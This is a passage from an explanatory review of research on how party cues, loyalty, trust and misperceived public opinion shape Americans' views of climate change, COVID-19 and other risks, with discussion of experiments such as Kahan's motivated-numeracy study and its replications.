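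Politicians and the economy had the largest influence on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements in favor of action and fell when Republicans voted against it. Droughts, floods and heat waves had no effect on national concern, and major scientific reports had only a slight one. News coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians' actions and the state of the economy. In their summary, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle and Jenkins add that *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary featuring former vice president Al Gore, raised concern strongly but briefly. They link the later declines to Republican campaigns against climate legislation, as well as to war and recession.

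The model accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, but nine years contain only 36 quarters, and a model with many possible causes can fit 36 points fairly well by luck. The researchers also report in a technical note that when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of the other factors had a statistically significant effect. They left that term out of their main results, arguing that with data of this kind it can hide real effects. Other statisticians might disagree, and the exact ranking of causes does not deserve much weight.

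Brulle and Carmichael later extended the data to cover 2001 through 2013 and used a different statistical method. Politicians and advocacy groups still mattered, and publicizing scientific information still did not. But this time weather also had an effect, so the earlier finding about weather may not be reliable. They called their conclusions tentative and said they had too few data to be sure about causes.

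A national index also can't show whose worry changed. If concern falls after Republican politicians attack a climate bill, Republican voters may have followed their leaders, or independents may have concluded that the science was in dispute.

### Following one side or recoiling from the other

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic leaders contributed more than Republican leaders to Republican voters' skepticism about climate change, because those voters reacted against the Democrats. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to track climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and software to measure which politicians appeared in climate news and what they said.

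Republican voters heard much more about climate change from Democrats than from their own leaders, according to the Breakthrough Institute essay. At times, more than half of climate stories mentioned leading Democrats, and 90 to 100 percent of those Democrats' messages supported climate science or action. Leading Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10 percent of stories, and their messages were mixed. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 percent of those messages cast doubt on the science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 percent opposed either the science or measures to cut emissions.

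The clearest example is Al Gore, who featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007. Around the time his film came out, 75 percent of Republicans viewed him unfavorably. According to ScienceBlog, Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four retired members of Congress, two from each party, who all said that Republican disagreement grew as climate change became closely associated with Democrats.

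In the polls, Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democrats appeared more often in climate news. This timing suggests that the coverage caused the skepticism but doesn't prove it, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it.

This goes beyond Zaller's formula. A probability can't be less than zero, so in his model a Democratic warning can at worst leave a Republican's opinion unchanged. Republicans would become more skeptical only by accepting messages of doubt from their own side, and Merkley and Stecula found few of those in the news. Either Democratic messages pushed Republicans away, or Republicans got their doubts from somewhere the researchers didn't look, perhaps talk radio or conversations with friends.

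Other studies suggest that people's own party influences them more than the other party does. Van Boven and Sherman report that in the climate-policy experiments, what people thought their own party supported predicted their opinions better than what they thought the other party supported. Bullock lists an experiment by Baum and Groeling in which people responded more to their own party's praise or criticism of a president than to the other party's. But Hertz (2021), repeating an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell, found that partisans change their policy views in response to leaders of both parties. Cohen's experiment can't separate the two parties' influence because his students always learned both parties' positions at once.

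Merkley and Stecula's finding that Democratic statements raised Republican skepticism is also compatible with Brulle's finding that they raised national concern. A speech that worries Democrats and independents more than it reassures Republicans will raise national concern and widen the gap between the parties.

### COVID-19

Views of COVID-19 divided by party within weeks, while views of climate change took decades to do so. At first, many Republican leaders called the virus a hoax or no worse than flu. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, Republican opinion shifted when these leaders changed their position as the situation got worse. Leaders' messages then diverged again, and so did their supporters' opinions and behavior.

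Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in late March 2020, about a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. Republicans were less worried than Democrats and less likely to have taken the precautions health officials recommended, but more supportive of restricting trade and travel across the border. Party predicted people's answers more consistently than anything else the researchers measured.

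People may misreport their precautions in a survey, so Hunt Allcott and colleagues used smartphone location data. People in more Republican areas reduced their movements less, even after the researchers accounted for population density, local rules, and local cases and deaths. Without those adjustments, the difference could have arisen simply because Democrats tend to live in crowded cities, where the virus struck first. In a survey, Republicans also thought that they were at less risk and that the pandemic would be less severe.

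None of this isolates the effect of leaders. When Republican politicians began to take the virus seriously, deaths were also rising, and their supporters may have been responding to that. Before the pandemic, Republicans and Democrats also watched different channels and had different views of government.

COVID-19 is evidence against the idea that only remote dangers divide people by party, because it was killing people within days of the first arguments about it. But like climate change in the 1990s, it was new and hard to understand without experts. Merkley and Stecula argue that leaders influence opinion more on subjects like these than on abortion, where most people made up their minds long ago. Cohen similarly expected a group to influence its members more when the matter was open to interpretation. If they are right, party cues should have considerable influence on opinions about AI.

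### When an argument contradicts the leader

In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether partisans ignore everything except their leader's position, as experiments like Cohen's can suggest. They showed Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, using 48 messages in all. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

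In a hypothetical example, a leader's opposition lowers support for a policy by 6 points, and a good argument raises it by 4 points among people who don't know the leader's position. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, support among those who heard both would fall by about 6 points, but if they took both into account, it would fall by about 2.

Tappin and colleagues' results fit the second pattern. Leaders did influence their supporters, but the arguments worked about as well with the leader's opposition as without it. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, writes that participants treated the cue and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". The pattern held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several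 further checks.

*Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports some evidence the other way. In an experiment, party identity limited the effect of a statement that scientists agree about climate change, at least among Republicans who knew a lot about the subject, the people Zaller would expect to resist most.

Tappin and colleagues' experiment also differs from ordinary life because everyone assigned to see an argument saw it. In Zaller's terms, the researchers made reception nearly certain and studied only acceptance. Outside an experiment, a loyal partisan may never come across the other side's best argument. The researchers also note that their participants learned a leader's position without the supporting talking points that partisan media usually provide. So party loyalty may still affect which arguments people encounter, even though it doesn't seem to stop them from learning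 from the ones they see.

### Whether leaders follow voters

Politicians also respond to their voters' concerns. The Republicans who voted against climate bills after 2008 may have done so because their constituents, worried about jobs, had already lost interest in climate change. In that case, Brulle and his colleagues would have found the same correlation even if voters weren't taking cues from party leaders.

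Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which cue a participant sees. There is also evidence from real politics. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two major welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to what their own parties had done. This shows that voters can follow leaders, though it doesn't rule out leaders also following voters.

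Van Boven and Sherman note that Republican politicians have widely opposed climate policies that ordinary Republicans generally support when asked directly. These politicians may worry less about the average supporter than about those who vote in primaries, the elections in which a party chooses its candidates. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina whom Van Boven and colleagues interviewed, lost his primary in 2010 after proposing a carbon tax. The proposal may not have been why he lost, but other Republicans could easily have taken his defeat as a warning.

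Supporters can resist even a very popular leader. When Trump recommended COVID-19 vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. His supporters had been hearing doubts about the vaccines for months, and his brief recommendation did not dispel them. Leaders probably have the most influence before their supporters have settled on a view that they expect the leader to share.

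### Messengers from the same side

If voters respond to who is speaking, a warning should work better when it comes from someone on their own side. The Breakthrough Institute essay cites research in which Republican leaders' statements agreeing with climate science reduced denial among Republicans. It also describes a 2019 study of Mark Lynas, a campaigner against genetically modified crops who came to support them. People who saw both his old and new arguments became more favorable to the crops than people who saw only a scientific argument.

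Surprise may be part of the reason. In Cohen's experiment, students on both sides preferred the generous welfare plan to the harsh one when Republicans were the sponsors, and the harsh plan seemed to do somewhat better when Democrats sponsored it. Cohen suggests that people may have more trust in speakers who argue against their expected bias.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested such messengers outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021). For a month, they showed online video advertisements to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. Each shared something with much of the audience, whether party, respect for the military or religion. The campaign raised, by several percentage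 points, Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and does harm.

The effect is modest, but larger than a skeptic about persuasion might expect from a few short videos. The advertisements combined sympathetic speakers with arguments, so the test can't show how much the speakers contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same script with a Democrat delivering it. The campaign also paid to reach its audience, whereas a former congressman giving a speech depends on news coverage.

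## Why people side with their group on a risk: loyalty or trust

A voter who adopts a party's view of a distant danger may want to stay on good terms with other supporters, or may trust the party to know more than its rival does. Party-cue experiments usually can't distinguish these motives, because both kinds of voter give the same answer. The difference matters to anyone trying to warn the public, because a better report won't do much to move people who are protecting their friendships, but people who distrust the report's source might listen to a different source.

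### The cost of disagreeing with friends

Identity-protective reasoning means weighing evidence to keep one's standing in a group rather than to be accurate. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) argue that such reasoning about climate change serves most people's interests. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Either might lose friends at work, but neither's opinion can noticeably change the climate.

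The argument can be put as a comparison. Siding with the group pays when

$$C > p \times B$$

where $C$ is the social cost of disagreeing, $p$ is the chance that one person's opinion changes what governments do, and $B$ is what that person gains if it does. If $p$ is one in 10 million and $B$ is worth $1 million, the right-hand side comes to 10 cents, and a single unpleasant lunch costs more than that.

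This assumes that people count only their own gains. If the right policy would save a million lives, the same one-in-10-million chance would save a tenth of a life on average, and an altruist might put up with many unpleasant lunches for that. But few people make this calculation, and Kahan and colleagues don't claim that anyone does. They think people unconsciously look for and believe whatever keeps them in good standing with their group.

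Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults to test the idea against a simpler one, that people underestimate climate change because they don't understand the science. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, then took tests of scientific knowledge and numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. The researchers grouped them by values rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect rank and dislike collective interference, gave climate change an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, gave it 7.4. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned toward one party.

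People who knew more were slightly less worried, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance explained low concern. Concern rose a little with knowledge and numeracy among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell a little among the individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored best on the tests. The same was true of nuclear power.

Those correlations are small. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences between people, so the survey is better evidence that scientific knowledge doesn't close the gap than that it widens the gap. As in the party-cue experiments on climate policy, people who know more may also follow politics more closely. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed to be tested in experiments.

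### The skin-cream experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, report the best-known of these experiments. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of a made-up study and asked what it showed. In one version the study tested a cream for skin rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

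| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream did harm, since 75 percent of the people who used it got better (223 of 298), compared with 84 percent of those who didn't (107 of 128). At a glance it seems to work because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream helpful.

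The other participants saw the same numbers in a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Depending on the headings, the right answer was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, which suits most Democrats, or more likely to rise, which suits most Republicans.

Most participants (59 percent) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, numerate people did much better than others, and party made no difference. In the gun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a highly numerate person was to answer correctly than a less numerate person with the same politics, according to Kahan and colleagues' statistical model.

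| | Right answer suits their side | Right answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

The gap between partisans whose side the data favored and those whose side it didn't was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people did the harder arithmetic only when the obvious answer threatened their side.

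The difference between 25 and 45 is the crucial result, and its margin of error is 16 points either way. It also depends heavily on people with very high scores. Only about a tenth of the sample, some 110 people spread over four versions of the problem, answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly.

In a less noticed result, a person with average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising after a ban than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. If so, the effect came from people's existing beliefs about guns rather than from loyalty, and it was about as large as the effect of party among the less numerate.

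### How reasonable people can hear the same report and end up apart

Bayes' rule describes how a person who cares only about accuracy should respond to evidence. In its odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

$H$ is a claim, for example that a distant danger is real, and $E$ is evidence, for example an official report warning about it. The first fraction on the right is the odds a person gave the claim beforehand. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the report would be if the danger were real than if it weren't, so it depends on how much the person trusts whoever wrote the report.

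In this invented example, three people read the same warning from a government science panel.

| | Belief before | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| David | 50% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Elena | 10% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |

Carla and David start out in agreement. David thinks the panel issues warnings whatever the facts are, so he learns nothing from its report, and he and Carla end up 25 points apart. Elena trusts the panel as much as Carla does but has always doubted the danger. The report triples the odds each woman gives the danger, but the gap between their estimates grows from 40 points to 50. All three followed the rule exactly, without thinking about their friends.

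If Carla is a Democrat and David a Republican, a survey would show the parties dividing over the report, just as identity-protective reasoning predicts. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raise this problem with climate change research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), arguing that most studies show that people with different politics respond differently to the same information. Those people may want to reach different conclusions, or they may want to be right but disagree about who is credible. Telling these apart requires evidence about people's motives, and most studies measure only their politics and their answers.

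It can be hard to tell whether people side with their group out of loyalty or trust. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reports Josh Pasek's finding that 72 percent of strong Republicans knew that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36 percent believed it themselves. Some who did not share the scientists' view may have been resisting a conclusion that would embarrass them among friends. Others may have thought, like David, that climate scientists would say this whether or not it was true.

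Trust can come from loyalty. If David distrusts the panel only because its conclusions are awkward for his party, his arithmetic is correct but the numbers he put into it are biased. But relying on people like oneself is often sensible because, as Kahan and colleagues point out, their knowledge is easier to judge.

Some evidence favors loyalty over trust as the explanation. Merkley and Stecula found that Democrats' endorsements of climate science made Republicans more skeptical. Ordinary distrust like David's does not easily explain this, because those Republicans would have to think Democrats more likely to give a warning when there is no danger than when there is one.

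Evidence from hurricanes points to trust instead. Bayes and colleagues describe a study that used smartphone locations in Florida and found that people in Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow an evacuation advisory in 2017. There was no such gap in earlier hurricanes. The argument about unpleasant lunches doesn't apply here, because people who wrongly ignore a hurricane warning can die, so those who stayed probably didn't believe the warning.

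### Attempts to repeat the skin-cream experiment

The Bayesian explanation can also account for Kahan's result. People tend to check a surprising answer more carefully than one they expected, and only numerate people will find the mistake if they check. A numerate Democrat who expects gun bans to work would then behave as Kahan and colleagues describe, even without any wish to please other Democrats.

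But the result may not be reliable. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found politically biased answers but failed to replicate the extra bias among numerate people. Kahan objected, in emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample was too small and too uniform in its politics and numeracy to test his finding. Sloman agreed that the sample was much smaller than Kahan's and included few conservatives, but stood by the report. Kahan was right about this study, because a sample with so few conservatives could hardly test a claim about both sides.

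His objection isn't enough to dismiss a large replication that Persson and colleagues published in 2021, which also failed to reproduce the numeracy effect. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most favorable analysis afterwards. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that didn't find the effect, though others describe its results as mixed. Kahan and Ellen Peters published their general reply to reports of failed replications four years earlier, so it doesn't cover this study.

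Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand set out to meet Kahan's objections in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough of the American population. They used the original numbers and tested five subjects: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

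Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether or not the answer suited them. On guns, the subject of the original experiment, more numerate people were if anything less biased. The bias was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and about 2 points among those above average.

Stagnaro and colleagues also asked what participants already believed about each subject. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, to 8 points. This is some of the better evidence that prior belief doesn't explain the whole effect, particularly because participants could do the arithmetic without trusting the imaginary researchers. But a survey question measures beliefs only roughly, so some of the apparent effect of identity may come from beliefs it missed.

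Yu and Opfer found a different result among 1,000 online participants. Numerate people were more biased when the researchers grouped participants by their earlier opinion about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity, which suggests that the bias came from prior belief rather than loyalty. This result deserves less weight than Stagnaro's because Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after analyzing data from 429 of the participants, and their sample contained far more Democrats than Republicans.

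The subject seems to matter too. Stagnaro and colleagues count *I’ll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), an Australian study of climate risk, as a successful replication. But *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how well they read data on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, although the parties were fighting about all three.

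A newer approach is to make the problem easier. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. At first, people did better when the right answer fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it greatly.

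So people apparently relied on their beliefs when the arithmetic was too much trouble, and accepted an unwelcome answer when they could see it. This doesn't fit well with a strong need to protect one's identity, though a person who badly wants to believe something may also give up that belief once the contrary evidence is plain. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Baker and colleagues that made the numbers in the table more lopsided but left participants to work out the proportions. This reduced the bias only a little.

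Together, the replications make it doubtful that clever people are generally the most biased. The weaker claim, that people lean toward the answer their side prefers, has held up better, but neither result shows that they do so to keep their friends.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 article of that name. They had participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted that temperatures would rise as much as the statement said when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

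Democrats presumably have less reason to dislike either remedy. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, about violent break-ins, people who favored gun control played down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

Kahan and colleagues similarly argue that individualists doubt environmental risks because they sense that acknowledging them would justify restrictions on business. But solution aversion doesn't require a group. A person with no politically active friends could still hate carbon taxes and hope they are unnecessary.

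Trust could even explain why people side with their group on a risk. Someone who hears that a new danger requires exactly the policy its discoverers have always wanted may reasonably suspect them of exaggerating. Campbell and Kay's results can't rule this out, but they suggest that the first remedy people associate with a risk could affect how seriously they take it. Neither a lack of scientific knowledge nor simple deference to a party would predict that effect.

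### Answers people don't believe

Some partisans may tell interviewers things they don't believe, because a survey lets them cheer for their side with no penalty for a wrong answer. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this by paying people for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties disagree. Small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount to people who admitted they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80 percent.

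Many of the partisan answers were therefore either shows of party loyalty or guesses. The payments for "don't know" provide especially strong evidence of this, because people who sincerely believed their party's version had no reason to take them.

Researchers can't easily use this method for distant risks. Nobody can check an answer about the sea level in 2080 by the end of an interview, so a researcher would have to pay people for agreeing with scientists. Among strong Republicans who know what scientists think but don't believe it, Pasek's figures suggest that many would give the scientists' answer to collect the money. The gap between the parties would then shrink even though nobody had become more worried.

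Behavior is better evidence than poll answers of what partisans believe about a risk. The Florida evacuations and phone data from the COVID-19 pandemic show that members of the two parties acted differently even when real harm was possible. Cheering for their party can't explain that difference, although it may explain a good part of the party gaps in ordinary polls, where people risk nothing by their answers.

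### Whether left and right are equally biased

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether liberals or conservatives are more biased toward their own side. They combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. In each experiment, people judged the same information when it favored their own side and when it favored the other. The average bias was practically the same for both groups, with a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

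Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that these experiments don't measure bias properly. By Bayes' rule, a liberal and a conservative with different prior beliefs should judge the same study differently, so the difference alone doesn't prove that either is unreasonable. They also cited other research linking conservatism to dogmatism and to less reflective thinking.

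The first objection is strong, but if the experiments can't show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased, they can't show that conservatives are more biased either. Personality research doesn't settle the question, because a person can be dogmatic in general and still read a particular table correctly. Stagnaro and colleagues' task comes closer to a fair test because it had right answers. They found no significant difference between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans in how numeracy affected bias.

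Even if both sides reason in the same way, one can be more accurate about a particular risk. Some Democrats correctly accept climate science because their friends do, and some Republicans wrongly reject it for the same reason.

### What loyalty and trust predict about attention

Almost all of these studies, like the party-cue experiments, give people the information, so they reveal little about which risks people would have looked into on their own or asked a government to deal with.

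If loyalty is the main influence, people whose friends dismiss a risk will probably avoid the subject, even in news from a source they trust, and be more willing to look into it when nobody will know. People whose friends take the risk seriously will probably bring it up often, since worrying about it earns approval, but may not bother to learn much. Loyalty could also reduce attention without changing belief. For example, a Republican who privately accepts climate science can stay on good terms with everyone by never mentioning it.

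If trust is the main influence, people's attention should follow their beliefs. They should look into dangers they think are likely and serious, and ignore warnings only from sources they distrust, no matter who is watching. Someone who accepts that a risk is grave but never thinks about it is then probably just busy with other things.

The most direct evidence comes from Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart, who showed people a mock page of Google results and recorded what they clicked on. According to Bayes and colleagues, conservative Republicans avoided the climate article more than liberal Democrats did when they could read about something else. When every article was about climate change, they spent less time reading. Presenting climate change as a public health issue kept liberal Democrats reading longer but had no effect on conservative Republicans.

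Bayes and colleagues see this as people avoiding information that conflicts with their politics. It could equally be lack of interest, since someone who thinks climate change is a minor problem has no more reason to read about it than about any other minor problem.

Extreme weather gives people a personal reason to find out the truth about climate change, so their response to it might help show whether they side with their group out of loyalty or trust. Internet searches about climate change increase after unusual temperatures, but in a study of 46 countries the effect was small and lasted only a few days. In the United States, people in Republican areas also pay more attention after extreme weather, though still less than people in Democratic areas. The increase suggests that loyalty doesn't stop people from looking for information when they want it, but either loyalty or trust could explain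 the remaining gap.

A better test would offer people the same article about a risk, vary whether it came from a source they trusted, and separately vary whether they expected their friends to see what they had read. If expecting friends to see it made the bigger difference, that would be good evidence for loyalty. The same test would work for AI, and researchers would learn most by running it before supporters of either party expect a particular view from one another.

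## How people misjudge what others think about a risk

People who want to stay on good terms with their group have to guess what its members think. These guesses are second-order beliefs (beliefs about what other people believe), and they can be wrong. If people worried about a risk wrongly think few others are worried, they may keep quiet. Others then hear little worry and make the same mistake.

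Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people have the same wrong idea of what most people think or do. College students, for example, have overestimated how common and popular drinking is among other students. In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence". According to her theory, people who fear isolation don't speak up when they believe they are in the minority, which makes their view seem even rarer and can lead more of them to stay quiet.

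Suppose 60 of 100 people in a town worry about a distant risk, but only a third of them ever mention it. Three-quarters of the other 40 say openly that the danger is nonsense. If $w$ is the share of people who are worried, and $s_w$ and $s_u$ are the shares of worried and unworried people who speak, then the worried share of the opinions people hear is

$$\frac{w \, s_w}{w \, s_w + (1-w) \, s_u} = \frac{0.6 \times \frac{1}{3}}{0.6 \times \frac{1}{3} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{4}} = 0.4$$

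Someone who takes these opinions as a fair sample will conclude that only 40 percent of people are worried, which gives worried people a reason to stay quiet. If worried people spoke as readily as everyone else, the town would hear from 45 of them and 30 unworried people, and the correct figure of 60 percent would be easy to guess.

The error arises only because one side is quieter than the other. If both were equally quiet, people would hear each view in the right proportion, though they might still conclude that nobody cares much about the subject.

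### Guesses about support for climate policy

For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 American adults in spring 2021. They asked participants to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported various policies. They then compared the estimates with Yale polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

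| | Actual share (%) | Average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66 | 43 |
| Support a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67 | 37 |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80 | 43 |
| Support a Green New Deal (clean energy and new jobs) | 66 | 38 |

About 80 to 90 percent of participants guessed too low on each item. Supporters of the policies outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, but the average participant believed supporters were a minority.

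Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats also put every figure below 50 percent. Very liberal people's estimates were 22 points too low on average, and very conservative people's were 33 points too low. Education made little difference, since estimates were off by 27 points among people with doctorates and 28 points among those who had not finished high school. Participants estimated opinion in their own state no more accurately than opinion in the country as a whole.

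Party therefore seems to increase an error that nearly everyone makes. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which would explain why conservatives guessed lowest. But this tendency alone should have led Democrats to guess too high. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that liberals often think their own views are rarer than they are, and that people's impressions of public opinion can be decades out of date.

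Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. People who have no idea often answer 50 percent, which is too low when the true figure is 66. Many participants did answer near 50, but many others answered around 25, and guessing alone would not bring the averages below 50.

The "actual" figures could also be too high. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* uses list experiments in Germany and the United States, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. This lets them express an embarrassing opinion without admitting to it. The results suggest that ordinary polls may miss some climate skeptics.

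Participants may also have been guessing how many Americans care enough to press for a policy, rather than how many would tell a pollster they support it. In Pew's January 2021 survey, 38 percent called climate change a top priority, which is close to the average guesses about policy support. The guesses would have been quite accurate as estimates of attention, though the match may be a coincidence.

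### Congressional staff and other countries

*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports an August 2016 survey of just over 100 congressional staffers, who have good reason to know what voters think because their employers need votes. Both staffers who favored regulating carbon dioxide and those who opposed it underestimated national support for it, and opponents underestimated it more. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some members of Congress get advice that makes a popular measure look politically risky.

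Mildenberger and Tingley also surveyed the public in the United States and China. In both countries, people's guesses leaned toward their own opinions but were generally too low. China has no party competition, so the error can occur without it.

Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk found the same error around the world. They surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, according to IZA's *Broad majority of global population supports climate action*. *Support for Climate Action is International, Broad and Deep* (2024) reports that people guessed, on average, that 43 percent of others in their country would say yes, and that people guessed too low in every country. American partisan sorting can't be the main cause of an error this widespread.

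But people can tell an interviewer they would give up income without having to do it. They may overstate their own willingness while judging their neighbors more realistically, in which case the share who would actually pay could be well below 69 percent. This is less of a problem for the policy questions, because supporting a tax in a survey doesn't commit anyone to a personal sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that people keep quiet about the climate. Across 63 countries, support for climate policies averaged 72 percent, but willingness to share climate information on social media averaged only 57 percent, according to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Willingness ranged from 18 percent in Latvia to 93 percent in Kenya. But many people dislike posting about any public issue, so the difference may have little to do with fear of being in the minority.

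An experiment by Geiger and Swim provides more direct evidence. American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change when the researchers led them to believe that their peers shared their views (as described by Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*).

### Mistakes about the other party and one's own

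Sparkman and colleagues asked about the whole country, so their results don't show whether people misjudge one party more than the other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 500 Democrats and Republicans about buying environmentally friendly products, then asked them to answer as a typical supporter of the other party would. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about one and a half standard deviations. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately favored them. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

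A Republican can buy an efficient refrigerator to save money without worrying about climate change, so this doesn't show that Democrats underestimate Republicans' concern about it by as much. But partisans seem to think too poorly of each other on other subjects too. Participants in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question.

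People can also misjudge opinion within their own party. Mildenberger and Tingley found that Republicans who held pro-climate views overestimated how many other Republicans shared them. This finding fits poorly with the spiral of silence, which would lead us to expect them to underestimate that number. If these Republicans keep quiet, it may be because they fear how party leaders or a few outspoken people would react.

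Partisans may be better at judging why the other side holds its views than how many people hold them. Mildenberger and Tingley asked people to imagine why someone would believe or disbelieve in climate change. Believers and skeptics gave similar reasons for each position.

### What happens when people learn the true figures

If people keep quiet because they underestimate how many others agree with them, accurate polling figures might help them speak up. In 2015, Mildenberger and Tingley told some American participants that 98 percent of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. This raised support for a US-China climate agreement by 0.35 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and by less among conservatives. But because the figure was about a foreign public, it may have made China seem more likely to keep its promises without changing what anyone felt able to say at home.

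Falk told Anthropocene Magazine (*You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act*, 2024) that telling people what others are willing to do about climate change may work better than telling them whether others consider it a problem. An earlier study by Falk and colleagues suggested that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about how their fellow citizens behave can make them more willing to act.

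Barnfield and colleagues ran a more demanding test around Germany's 2021 election. They surveyed 2,801 people and showed half of them a graphic of real poll results, including 73 percent support for taxing aviation fuel and 78 percent for closing all coal-fired power plants by 2038. About two weeks later, 2,019 of the participants answered a second survey.

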